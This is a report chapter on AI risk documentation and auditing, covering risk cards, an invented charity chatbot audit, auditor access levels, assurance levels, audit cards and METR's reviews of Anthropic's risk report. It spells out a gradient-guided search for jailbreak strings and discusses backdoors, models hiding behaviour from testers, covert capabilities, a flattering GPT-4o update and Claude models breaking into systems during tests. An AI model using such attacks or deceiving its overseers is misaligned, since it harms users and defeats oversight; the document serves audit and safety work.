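The cards are still used in garak, a program that tests language models automatically. As of June 2026, its documentation included eight tests based on the cards, each with a link to the original. The tests contain 27 prompts in total, and three have only one each. They are a quick check for obvious faults, far less thorough than the manual testing that Derczynski and colleagues recommend.

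### AI Risk Profiles

A company choosing between two chatbots may not want to read dozens of risk cards. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2024) proposed a report of a few pages that summarises the risks of one system, mainly for corporate buyers and regulators. Sherman and Eisenberg both worked at Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks.

A profile begins with a summary of the main risks and a description of the system, its intended uses and its developer's reputation. A table then shows which of nine categories of risk apply and whether the developer has taken steps against each:

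- abuse and misuse
- compliance
- environmental and societal impact
- explainability and transparency
- fairness and bias
- long-term and existential risk
- performance and robustness
- privacy
- security

The rest covers test results and compliance with eight laws and standards, such as the GDPR.

Sherman and Eisenberg wrote profiles of Claude, OpenAI's GPT services, Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Midjourney from public information, without the developers' help. They could include facts that a developer might prefer to omit, but they couldn't see internal tests. Profiles written this way depend heavily on how much the developer has published.

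A green tick in the table means that the developer has done something to reduce a risk, compared with a model trained only to perform well and run on infrastructure with lax policies. A weak filter gets the same tick as a strong one. Sherman and Eisenberg warn that reducing a risk doesn't eliminate it. They considered giving scores instead, but decided that without data on actual harms, the scores would mostly reflect the profiler's own biases. That is a fair reason to avoid false precision, but a buyer in a hurry will probably still read a column of ticks as approval.

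Risk profiles and risk cards could work well together, with the profile giving the buyer an overview and the cards suggesting what to test. A profile can't replace the cards, because it describes the risks of the system in general. Credo AI later announced a registry of AI suppliers and gave the example of a company that decides to work with OpenAI and can then quickly approve further uses of its models. This is convenient, but risky if the first use was drafting adverts and the next is advising patients.

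### Cards for a particular use

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) starts from a planned application instead. The software takes a description of the application and a risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, breaks the claim that the risk applies into smaller claims, and searches the web for evidence on each. The resulting card lists the evidence for or against the risk, with links. This could save work on the harm references field, where invented sources are a real danger. When the team asked the language model GPT-OSS-120B for supporting citations, only 19% of the 75 they checked were correct in every detail.

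The team tested LITMUS on 200 cases based on real incidents and 120 invented cases in which the risk was supposed to be irrelevant. It recognised the risk in 196 of the real cases but also reported a risk in 33 of the invented ones. When the team reworded the claim to deny the risk, false alarms fell to 11 and misses rose from 4 to 23. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that the wording makes little difference, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

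The evidence can also be irrelevant. One example card, for software that analyses data on a fleet of vehicles, lists exposure to toxic content as a risk with a probability of 0.98, because AI training data from public websites often contains toxic text. Another case was based on the property company Zillow's losses from inaccurate price predictions. The search found papers on accurate house-price models, and LITMUS rejected the risk that had actually occurred.

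Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that a new hazard will go unnoticed if there is no literature on it, and they want experts to look for such risks separately. Their cards also leave out likelihood, severity and differences between the groups affected. A person would still have to work out who could be harmed and what would have to happen before the harm occurred, and these parts of a risk card depend most on knowing the application.

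## Assessing a deployment with risk cards

A risk card describes a risk in general, so someone still has to assess how serious it is in a particular product. In the procedure Derczynski and colleagues offer, an auditor defines the system and its setting, selects the relevant cards and chooses assessors. The assessors plan and carry out tests for each card and record every result. The auditor then compiles a report and adds any new findings to the shared collection.

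The example below is invented, including its test results. A housing charity wants a chatbot on its website to answer tenants' questions about rent, repairs and eviction, in English and Bengali. A small software firm has built it on another company's hosted model and connected it to the charity's advice pages.

### Defining the system and its setting

The auditor starts with a plain description of the deployment: "A tenant types a question into a box on the charity's website, and the chatbot replies in the same language, using the charity's advice pages." They also record the exact model version, the system prompt, the date of the advice pages, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary.

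The auditor asks the assessors to test the model through the website, which tenants will use, because it adds a filter and a link to the charity's phone line. Testing through the API would be faster but would leave these out.

Derczynski and colleagues expect this description to change as the planned use becomes clearer. In this example, a staff member mentions that advisers intend to paste the chatbot's answers into their emails. Tenants would assume that an adviser had checked those answers, so the auditor adds this use to the description.

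### Selecting the cards

To narrow down the cards, the auditor asks who will use the system, what they expect from it, what they will type in, who will see the output, what they will do with it, and who is liable if the output is wrong. For the charity, the users are worried people who trust its name. They may type in their address or immigration status, and they may act on an answer before speaking to anyone.

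| Card | Decision | Reason | Assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated or false information | Selected | A tenant who gets a wrong deadline could lose their home | Two housing advisers who both read Bengali |
| Downplaying credible threats | Selected | Some tenants ask how to leave a violent partner | A domestic abuse caseworker |
| Bad medical advice | Selected | Questions about mould often mention a child's asthma | A nurse |
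| Demands for personal information | Selected | A tenant may reveal details that put them at risk | The charity's data protection officer and a tenant |
| Negative stereotypes | Selected | Landlords turn away some groups, and the chatbot might repeat their reasons | Tenants from those groups |
| Prompt extraction | Rejected | The instructions contain no secrets, and the charity would happily publish them | – |
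| Cyber weapon instructions | Rejected | An attacker can already use the same model directly | – |
| Profanity | Rejected | Tenants need to quote abusive messages, so a chatbot that avoids swear words could fail them | – |

The medical card is easy to overlook because nobody at the charity thinks of the chatbot as giving health advice. The profanity card shows that standards depend on the audience. Derczynski and colleagues give the example of an online investors' forum whose members cheerfully describe themselves in terms that would offend people elsewhere.

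The auditor keeps a record of why each card was rejected, since those reasons can stop being true. For example, if the firm later lets the chatbot open tenants' case files, its instructions may contain something worth stealing. For a general-purpose model with no specific audience, the assessors can work through the full set of cards instead of selecting some.

### Choosing the assessors

Assessors need to know enough to recognise the harm. A software tester could see nothing wrong with "you have 28 days to reply". Derczynski and colleagues think people from a stereotyped group are the best judges of which stereotypes are harmful. They also want the report to describe the assessors' backgrounds, because these affect the assessors' judgements.

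They also recommend separating the assessors from the model's provider. The software firm's staff can explain how the chatbot works, but shouldn't score it. Because the charity also has an interest in launching the chatbot, it recruits the caseworker, the nurse and the tenants from outside. The report discloses that the two advisers and the data protection officer work for the charity.

### Probing the model

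For each card, the assessors agree beforehand on what counts as a harmful answer, how many probes (test messages) to send and how long to spend. The advisers count an answer as harmful if a tenant who followed it could lose money, a legal right or their home. An answer that is merely incomplete doesn't count. They plan 200 probes, half in each language.

The card's sample prompts are only a starting point, and assessors should expect some to fail. Derczynski and colleagues suggest rewording prompts, repeating them, changing the model's settings and putting the request in another form, such as a poem or a data file. The housing charity's advisers vary the prompts to match how tenants are likely to write. They paste in official letters, misspell words, leave out dates and ask the important question in the fourth message.

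The assessors log every probe, including the ones that produce a good answer. Otherwise, readers of the report could learn that the chatbot had given six dangerous replies, but not whether that was six out of ten or six out of 200.

### The results

| Card | Probes | Harmful answers | Share (95% interval) | What went wrong | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated or false information | 200 | 6 | 3% (1.4% to 6.4%) | Wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice | Fix before launch |
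| Downplaying credible threats | 80 | 4 | 5% (2.0% to 12.2%) | Advised talking things over with a violent partner | Fix before launch |
| Bad medical advice | 60 | 2 | 3.3% (0.9% to 11.4%) | Told a parent to wait before seeing a doctor about a wheezing child | Refer health questions to a medical helpline |
| Demands for personal information | 100 | 0 | 0% (0% to 3.7%) | Nothing found | Launch, and warn tenants not to share sensitive details |
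| Negative stereotypes | 120 | 1 | 0.8% (0.1% to 4.6%) | Assumed that a tenant with a foreign name had no right to rent | Change the instructions and retest |

The intervals come from the Wilson method, which Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, also uses for small tests. The simplest method adds and subtracts a margin around the observed share, but after zero failures it gives a margin of zero, as if 100 clean probes had proved the system perfect. With p for the observed share, n for the number of probes and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson limits are

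(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For six harmful answers in 200 probes, this gives 3.9% ± 2.5%, or about 1.4% to 6.4%.

### What six in 200 means

The 3% comes from the advisers' probes, so it would be wrong to use it to predict 30 dangerous answers a month if 1,000 tenants use the chatbot. The advisers asked only about eviction and looked for awkward cases, while many tenants will ask about other things, such as how to report a broken boiler. But tenants leave out facts that an adviser would know to include, so the chatbot might do worse on their eviction questions.

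The interval also accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the probes are independent, but the advisers wrote several versions of the same situation. It also assumes that their judgements are correct. Suppose both advisers marked four answers as harmful, one of them marked nine more, and a solicitor agreed with two of those nine. The total would be six, but a stricter or more lenient solicitor could have made it anything from four to 13.

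The wrong answers are more useful than the percentage. One was in English and five in Bengali. If the two languages had the same failure rate, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five, so the counts alone are weak evidence of a language problem. But the advisers read the five Bengali answers and found that all of them gave a deadline from an old advice page, which the charity had updated in English but forgotten to update in Bengali.

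The auditor can now recommend that the charity replace the old page and that the chatbot stop stating deadlines. The chatbot should instead link to a page that an adviser has checked and give the phone number. The advisers should then repeat the 200 probes and write 200 new ones, because the firm may have fixed only the questions it has seen. Even with no failures in 200 answers, the failure rate on such questions could be as high as about 1.9%, so the chatbot should keep linking to the checked page after it passes.

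This restriction is worthwhile whether the failure rate is 3% or 0.3%, because the harm is severe and a tenant has no reason to doubt the answer. If the charity wants to know the failure rate in ordinary use, its advisers can read a random sample of real conversations after launch, with the tenants' permission.

### The report and the shared collection

The auditor's report gives the dates, the version tested, the assessors' backgrounds and hours, the rejected cards, the results and the recommendations, with the full log attached. The charity might launch the chatbot for repairs first. It would have to check that eviction questions go to an adviser, because a tenant who asks about rent arrears may already have an eviction notice.

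The last step is to contribute new findings. The auditor could write a narrower card on wrong legal deadlines and include a sample exchange in Bengali, since the starter set is in English. An ordinary question about an eviction letter is of little use to an attacker, so the charity can share it freely.

### Human or automated judgement

Derczynski and colleagues recommend manual testing rather than relying on scores from automatic classifiers, for four reasons. Classifiers miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text, and their makers often don't explain how they define harm. Classifiers also work best in languages with plenty of data. They become outdated as language changes after their training. For example, some filters treated any message containing "toot" as profane, which caused trouble on Mastodon, a social network where a post was called a toot. Assessors who see only a score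 don't learn how the model fails, and may not notice when the score becomes meaningless.

The tests based on the starter set illustrate the first problem. The automatic testing program garak checks for quack medicine by looking for keywords, and for humanlike behaviour by looking for first-person pronouns. A chatbot that replied "I can't help with that" would fail the check for humanlike behaviour because it used "I".

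A language model makes a better judge than a list of words, but it can look more reliable than it is. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares six models with human annotators who had checked documents for defects such as false facts and broken program logic. On Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.92 with each other, and the best model scored 0.57 against them. Three models judged about the same share of documents defective as the annotators did, but they flagged different documents. Anyone testing an automatic judge should therefore compare it with people on each answer as well as on the total.

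The language problem also persists. Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, in each of six languages. It gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts in the other five languages, including eight of 75 in Bengali. The numbers are rough because software translated the requests and scored the answers. Gaikwad argues that automated attackers search a fixed list of harms better than people do but can't notice what the list leaves out. That seems right, although the second point also applies to a person working through a set of risk cards. Gaikwad's own test was automated, and it found the gap because a person had decided to test other languages.

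Cost is the main argument for automation. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports paying 8.3 cents per human label on German TikTok comments and 0.1 cents per GPT-5.2 label. At those prices, labelling the charity's 560 answers once would cost about $46 with human labellers or 56 cents with the model. The human price was for crowd workers, though, and housing advisers and nurses cost far more. If writing, reading and logging a probe takes five minutes, 560 probes take 47 hours, and the charity would have to repeat that work whenever the model changes.

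Human assessors are also inconsistent. When Hakimi and colleagues asked people whether comments were hostile to immigrants, agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Tirupathi and colleagues asked three experts whether a text supported or contradicted a claimed risk, and pairs of experts agreed 62% of the time on average. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with people who attack models to test them, reports that practitioners value human judges but have no standards for choosing them.

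Clearer questions help both people and models. In an early trial, Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators for a single overall judgement, and agreement was very low. They then split it into two questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels outperformed those trained on human labels, but only when GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions. Hakimi and colleagues still used human labels to compare the classifiers.

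The case for human judgement is weaker than it was in 2023, because a language model can follow a written definition and a team can update that definition in minutes. The argument about learning still holds, because an adviser had to read the answers to find the old Bengali page. The charity should have people write the first probes, define harm and read every answer. A model could then repeat the probes with each update, while advisers check every answer it flags and a random sample of the rest.

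### Drafting risk reports automatically

Software can also help with an earlier step, deciding which risks to consider. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, built a tool that drafts the risk section of a model's documentation from its description. It draws on 2,672 model cards with original risk text and 649 cases from the AI Incident Database. The tool works as follows:

1. It finds the model cards and incidents whose descriptions are most similar to the new model's. The team settled on ten matches.
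2. GPT-4o extracts the risks from these, rewrites them in a standard form, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions", and sorts them into categories.
3. Another tool suggests uses of the model. RiskRAG takes the four likeliest as examples and links each risk to the uses where it is relevant.
4. RiskRAG adds ways to reduce each risk, also taken from similar cards.
5. It ranks the risks by how many of the uses they affect, and gives extra weight to those that have already caused a real incident.

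Rao and colleagues tested the first two steps on popular models whose cards already listed risks. The tool found 75% of the listed risks, but only 20% of its suggestions were on the cards. Because the cards were incomplete, the share of relevant suggestions may be higher than 20%. The team reviewed the results for ten models and judged most of the risks missing from the cards relevant.

In the first of two user studies, 50 developers wrote an email asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants, once with RiskRAG's report and once with the original card. They rated RiskRAG higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40 out of 5) and for suggesting ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08), and 74% preferred it. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how easy the risks were to understand or how relevant they were to the task.

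In the second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for a media company and explained their choice. RiskRAG's reports led to better explanations, as scored by three of the researchers, though the improvement wasn't significant for the media professionals. In each group, between 58% and 70% preferred RiskRAG.

Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading a risk report. Rao and colleagues' test found no significant difference in this drop between RiskRAG and the other report, though they say it was larger with RiskRAG and take this as a sign of more careful thinking. They picked pairs of models with no right answer, so the study can't show that anyone chose better.

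RiskRAG infers a model's risks from similar models and never runs the model itself. It once listed creating misleading images as a risk of a model that only describes images. The team expects developers to correct such mistakes. Its ranking would also be a poor fit for the charity, since a wrong eviction deadline affects only one kind of use and might end up near the bottom. The charity could use the report to check for missing cards, but the charity would still have to do all the probing.

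*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) starts from the product instead and matches it with past incidents. For a digital wallet, the tool suggested a case in which users of a chatbot service could see each other's private conversations. This could help an auditor think of risks from outside the product's own field. The evidence that it improves assessments is weak. GPT-4o preferred its suggestions to those of a simple text search in 86% of comparisons, but GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings used to train the tool. The 21 people who tried it rated their risk plans more highly afterwards, but there was no control group, and rethinking a plan for an hour without the tool might have had the same effect.

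### Responsibility and care for assessors

Nobody owns a risk card, and it can also be unclear who should do the assessment. Derczynski and colleagues describe a model that one company releases, a second developer adapts and a third builds into an app. They don't say which of the three should assess it, but they do say that any model with many users or a sensitive use, such as mental health or law, should come with careful risk documentation.

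In the example, the model's developer knows nothing about eviction notices, and the software firm knows little about tenants. The charity is in the best position to assess the deployment, but it can't see when the model changes, so it should require the firm to give notice of every update. It should also name one person who decides whether to test again. CDDO's *Purpose of the Toolkit*, guidance from the UK government's digital office, similarly recommends that an identifiable "AI governance officer" lead the team that manages AI risks.

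Assessors also have to read harmful text, sometimes for hours, and Derczynski and colleagues accept that no precaution fully prevents the effects on them. Someone who has lived through domestic abuse may be the best judge of whether an answer downplays a threat, but may also find the work most distressing. The charity should let assessors turn down a card without giving a reason, limit the length of sessions and pay for support. A model could filter out the worst answers first, although someone would still have to check the rest.

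Derczynski and colleagues also warn that organisations can treat a completed form as a substitute for fixing the problem. The charity could file its results table and launch with the old Bengali page still in place. Giving each recommendation a deadline and a named person would make that harder.

### Documented uses

Few uses of risk cards are documented. The clearest is the set of eight tests in the program garak. The test for quack medicine is a single question about the benefits of vaginal steaming. According to *garak* (2024), the paper that describes the program, users can also sort its results by risk card. Both uses are automatic, so they involve the cards but not most of the procedure, including the choice of assessors.

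Two later research projects use their own formats. Tirupathi and colleagues designed a card template for particular applications, while Rao and colleagues started from model cards, partly because describing one model fully would take many risk cards. No organisation appears to have published a complete assessment following all of Derczynski and colleagues' steps. Companies may have completed one privately, but there is no public evidence on how long the procedure takes, whether two teams would reach the same conclusions or whether it prevents harm. A charity that tried it could help by publishing the hours it spent and its log along with its results.

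## Who audits, with what access, and how the audit is reported

The housing charity's assessors tested its chatbot by typing messages into a website and reading the replies, which was enough to find an out-of-date eviction deadline. An auditor judging whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon, or whether it hides its behaviour from testers, usually needs more access than that, and the developer decides how much to give.

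### What each kind of access can establish

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. One reply containing a working attack is enough to prove that a system fails, but the auditor can't prove that the system is safe on inputs nobody tried, or reliably tell a filter's refusals from the model's.

With white-box access, an auditor can fine-tune the model and see its weights and activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text). For example, an auditor could fine-tune a model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses and find out whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also describes "grey-box" access, which covers everything between black-box and white-box access, such as seeing the probability the model gives to each possible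 next word.

Training records are part of "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor can use these to trace a fault to its cause and to aim new tests at weak points. For instance, someone who could only query Claude Mythos 5 would not have known that Anthropic had chosen it over a version trained with more exercises about appropriate boundaries.

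Staff interviews can reveal doubts that nobody wrote down. An outsider who had talked to OpenAI's testers would probably have heard about their unease over the GPT-4o update that flattered users. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, interviewed key employees when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It also received internal documents and written answers. Employees can be mistaken, and they have reasons to defend their own work, so an auditor should ask for records that support what they say.

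### Why black-box testing isn't enough

As of January 2024, publicly known outside audits of the leading private models relied on black-box access and a few documents such as model cards. Casper and colleagues argued that this was too little. With only black-box access, an auditor has to guess which inputs to try, which is a poor way to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

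Access makes a big difference when searching for jailbreaks. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether adding some 20-token string to a harmful request would stop the model from refusing it. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to change just one of the 20. With black-box access, the auditor has to try them one at a time.

With white-box access, the auditor can start by defining a loss,

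L = −log p(agreeing reply | request + string),

which falls as the model becomes more likely to agree. One pass backwards through the network then gives the gradient gᵢ, which shows how L responds to small changes in the numbers that represent the token at position i. If those numbers are e₁ for the current token and e₂ for a possible replacement, the effect of the swap is roughly

change in L ≈ (e₂ − e₁) · gᵢ.

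The auditor can therefore rank all two million swaps after a single pass, test a few hundred of the most promising, keep the best one and repeat. Testing is still necessary because replacing a whole token isn't a small change, which makes the ranking approximate. If this search fails to break the model, the auditor has much better evidence of the model's strength than a few days of manual attempts could give.

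An auditor should report white-box and black-box results separately, because people attacking a hosted model can't see its gradients and a white-box attack may exaggerate the danger. White-box results are still relevant to hosted models, since attackers can develop an adversarial string on an open-weight model and then try it on a hosted one, and weights sometimes leak. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the concern about exaggeration doesn't apply, and an auditor with only black-box access would see less of the model than anyone who downloads it.

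Casper and colleagues conclude that audits that need more scrutiny need more access. They also conclude that every audit report should state what access the auditors had, because readers can't interpret the results without it.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers worry that auditors will leak model weights or reveal training methods that competitors would like to copy. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

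They propose three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical.** The auditor runs any analysis they like on the model through an interface, but can't copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, and it allows nearly everything that full access does.
- **Physical.** The auditor works in a secure room on the developer's premises.
- **Legal.** The auditor signs confidentiality terms like those that already bind auditors in other industries.

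Brundage and colleagues add that a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site. It could also have an AI system summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly.

These measures should protect weights better than they protect ideas, because an auditor who has no copy of the model will still remember how the developer trained it. That is a good reason for the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues want when people move between audit work and industry, although these periods will be a burden in a small field.

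Companies also see outside evaluators as a way to avoid publishing sensitive material. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety information, such as details of computing power and training, could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to study the information and publish their evidence and reasoning. It says they need expertise in how evaluations go wrong and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This is reasonable if readers can find out what the evaluators were unable to publish.

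### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most capable models to cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal; information security, including theft of a model or of users' data; and social effects of wide use, such as addiction to AI. In each category, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

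They also argue that auditing one model at a time leads to "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a conclusion about the whole from a test of one component. A model can pass every test while the company guards its weights badly or lets its managers ignore the safety team. A company can also cause harm with a model it never releases. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, before any customer was involved. An audit of the finished product would not have covered how Anthropic and its partners ran those tests.

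METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued that assessing a company periodically is much more promising for this type of risk than assessing a single model when it goes public. That seems right for agents that a company uses for months before launch, but models still need a check at release, particularly if their weights are open.

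### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence behind them, which is why Brundage and colleagues give each audit an AI Assurance Level (AAL):

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mostly about a particular system | A good deal of what the company says | Yes. It was the peak of practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI |
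| AAL-2 | More non-public information, about the company as well as its models | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access, across the company's relevant systems and processes | Fewer assumptions again | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect deliberate deception | Nothing important: the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

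AAL-4 is so demanding because a dishonest company can produce the same paperwork as an honest one. It might show auditors a well-behaved model while running another one elsewhere. To rule this out, auditors would have to account for all of the company's computing power, which they cannot yet do reliably. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research and trials that would make the two highest levels possible.

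The levels grade confidence in the findings rather than the safety of the model, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude that a system is dangerous. The boundaries between levels leave room for judgement, and companies will want to claim the higher level. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. Their proposal would still be demanding for auditors, who would have to disclose their financial relationships, let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and withdraw findings automatically once a key assumption no longer holds.

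### What an audit card records

An assurance level is a single grade, and the audit card proposed by Staufer and colleagues gives readers the details behind it. They based the format on 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews. The card has three principles that apply throughout an audit and six features that describe how the audit was done. The information can go in a separate document or in a section of a model or system card.

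Staufer and colleagues then used the format to grade 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025. Each report got 2 for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out:

| Item | What the auditors should report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| *Principles* | | |
| Justifications | Why they chose these methods and measures, and why they read the results as they do | 1.10 |
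| Assumptions | What they took for granted, such as how a test relates to real use | 0.56 |
| Limitations | What the evidence can't support | 1.30 |
| *Features* | | |
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and purpose, and what would make the findings obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
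| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen, who paid them and on what terms | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can send corrections | 1.10 |
| All nine items | | 0.86 |

Most reports described their tests reasonably well but gave little detail about the conditions in which the testers worked. Only seven of the 20 mentioned access or resources, only three mentioned anything under integrity, and none covered either item comprehensively. Those three mostly described contracts with the people who provided a human baseline for the tests, not with the auditors. No report specified what would make its findings obsolete. Scores also varied within a single company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44.

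Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a report that admitted to having no outside review, and explained why, would have scored 2 for that item. Many of the documents were also developers' own papers about their models, where a statement of how the auditors were selected might seem irrelevant. But these papers alone don't explain the low integrity score, because seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, and all seven scored zero on it.

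Access and integrity are also the items readers need most, because a clean result is weaker evidence if the test was as short as SecureBio's test of Astra or if the developer could have blocked publication.

### What the frameworks and the interviews showed

Rules and policies did little to fill these gaps. Staufer and colleagues checked whether 21 governance frameworks, including laws, international statements and AI companies' own policies, required or recommended reporting each item. Only eight covered integrity. Only two covered access and resources: the EU's AI Act, read together with a draft of its Code of Practice, and an international scientific report on AI safety. None of the six company policies covered access. The frameworks consistently called for assessments of models but did not always specify who should carry them out, when, how or for what purpose.

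The ten experts interviewed worked on evaluations in companies, non-profits and government. Several said that people judge evaluators informally, by reputation and earlier work. That can work while the field is small enough for everyone to know each other, but it will get harder as new firms enter the market. Some reports leave out details about the evaluators because the writers run out of time or think the technical description is enough. The experts also described tension between thorough testing and launch dates, and several wanted guidance on how long an evaluation should take.

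They thought other evaluators used the reports more than policymakers, who have little time and often read them only at a high level. A nine-part card won't fix that by itself. Staufer and colleagues want an executive summary for non-technical readers, which is probably the part a minister's adviser would read.

Filling in a card also takes time away from testing, which matters most for a small team with a short deadline. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a card doesn't prove that its contents are true. The burden seems acceptable for access and integrity, because auditors already know how many days they had and who could stop them publishing, and could report both in a few sentences.

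### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review METR published in October 2026 shows what such a disclosure looks like and how much it affects the way a result is read. In August, Anthropic had published a 186-page report on the risks of its models, covering February to July. It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want, which might lead it to do serious damage while working with little supervision inside Anthropic or for a customer.

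The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from eight claims, which focus on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and one it calls "Model 2". The main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing, that they are unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways Anthropic hasn't found, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably stop a model that tried to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic calls this last outcome only "somewhat likely" if the model has hidden misalignment that affects everything it does.

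Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Some of METR's earlier reviews drew on more evidence. In March, for example, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of Claude Opus 4.6 when it examined Anthropic's sabotage report on the model.

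Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

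The level of risk a reviewer can vouch for depends on which of the developer's claims the reviewer accepts. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer estimates a 5% chance that its model is secretly misaligned, a 5% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A reviewer who trusts only the estimate of the model's abilities can defend only the claim that the risk is at most 5%. The reviewer may well think the true risk is much lower, but has less evidence for that.

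METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 rests mainly on their limited capabilities, so it gives little reassurance about later models, which are likely to be more capable. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that their capabilities could change suddenly with scale. If Anthropic had underestimated their covert capabilities, METR's main reason for agreeing would no longer hold. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

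In the terms of an audit card, the review looks like this:

| Item | METR's review |
|---|---|
| Justifications | The risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited |
| Assumptions | Anthropic's internal report describes its evidence accurately |
| Limitations | A light review; the reviewers doubted that the methods would reveal a higher risk |
| Who | Three named METR staff |
| What | One section of one report, on models that Anthropic had by July 2026 |
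| How | Critical reading of Anthropic's argument and evidence |
| Access and resources | The internal report only, including examples that the public version left out |
| Integrity | Anthropic could veto or redact the review and did neither; METR takes no payment from AI companies |
| Review | Anthropic commented before publication, and METR made minor changes |

The assumptions entry follows from the access entry. Reviewers who see only a company's own account can find gaps and weak arguments in it, but they can't discover facts the company left out. The review would therefore probably rank no higher than AAL-1, although its conclusions were blunt. It also came out more than two months after the report it examined, so it works better as a check on Anthropic's reasoning than as a pre-release audit.

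The disclosures about integrity improve on the METR reports in Staufer and colleagues' survey, all of which scored zero for that item. The reviewers stated that Anthropic had a veto, that it made no redactions and that no conclusion changed during its review. Without that statement, a reader who learned of the veto later would have wondered what the original draft said. The payment entry needs qualifying because AI companies have given METR access and tokens, or free use of their models, for its research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

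### When deeper access means more redaction

Two weeks later, METR published work based on much deeper access. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed staff and saw sensitive internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

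This access also affected METR's view of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR probably could not have reached that view with any confidence from the report alone.

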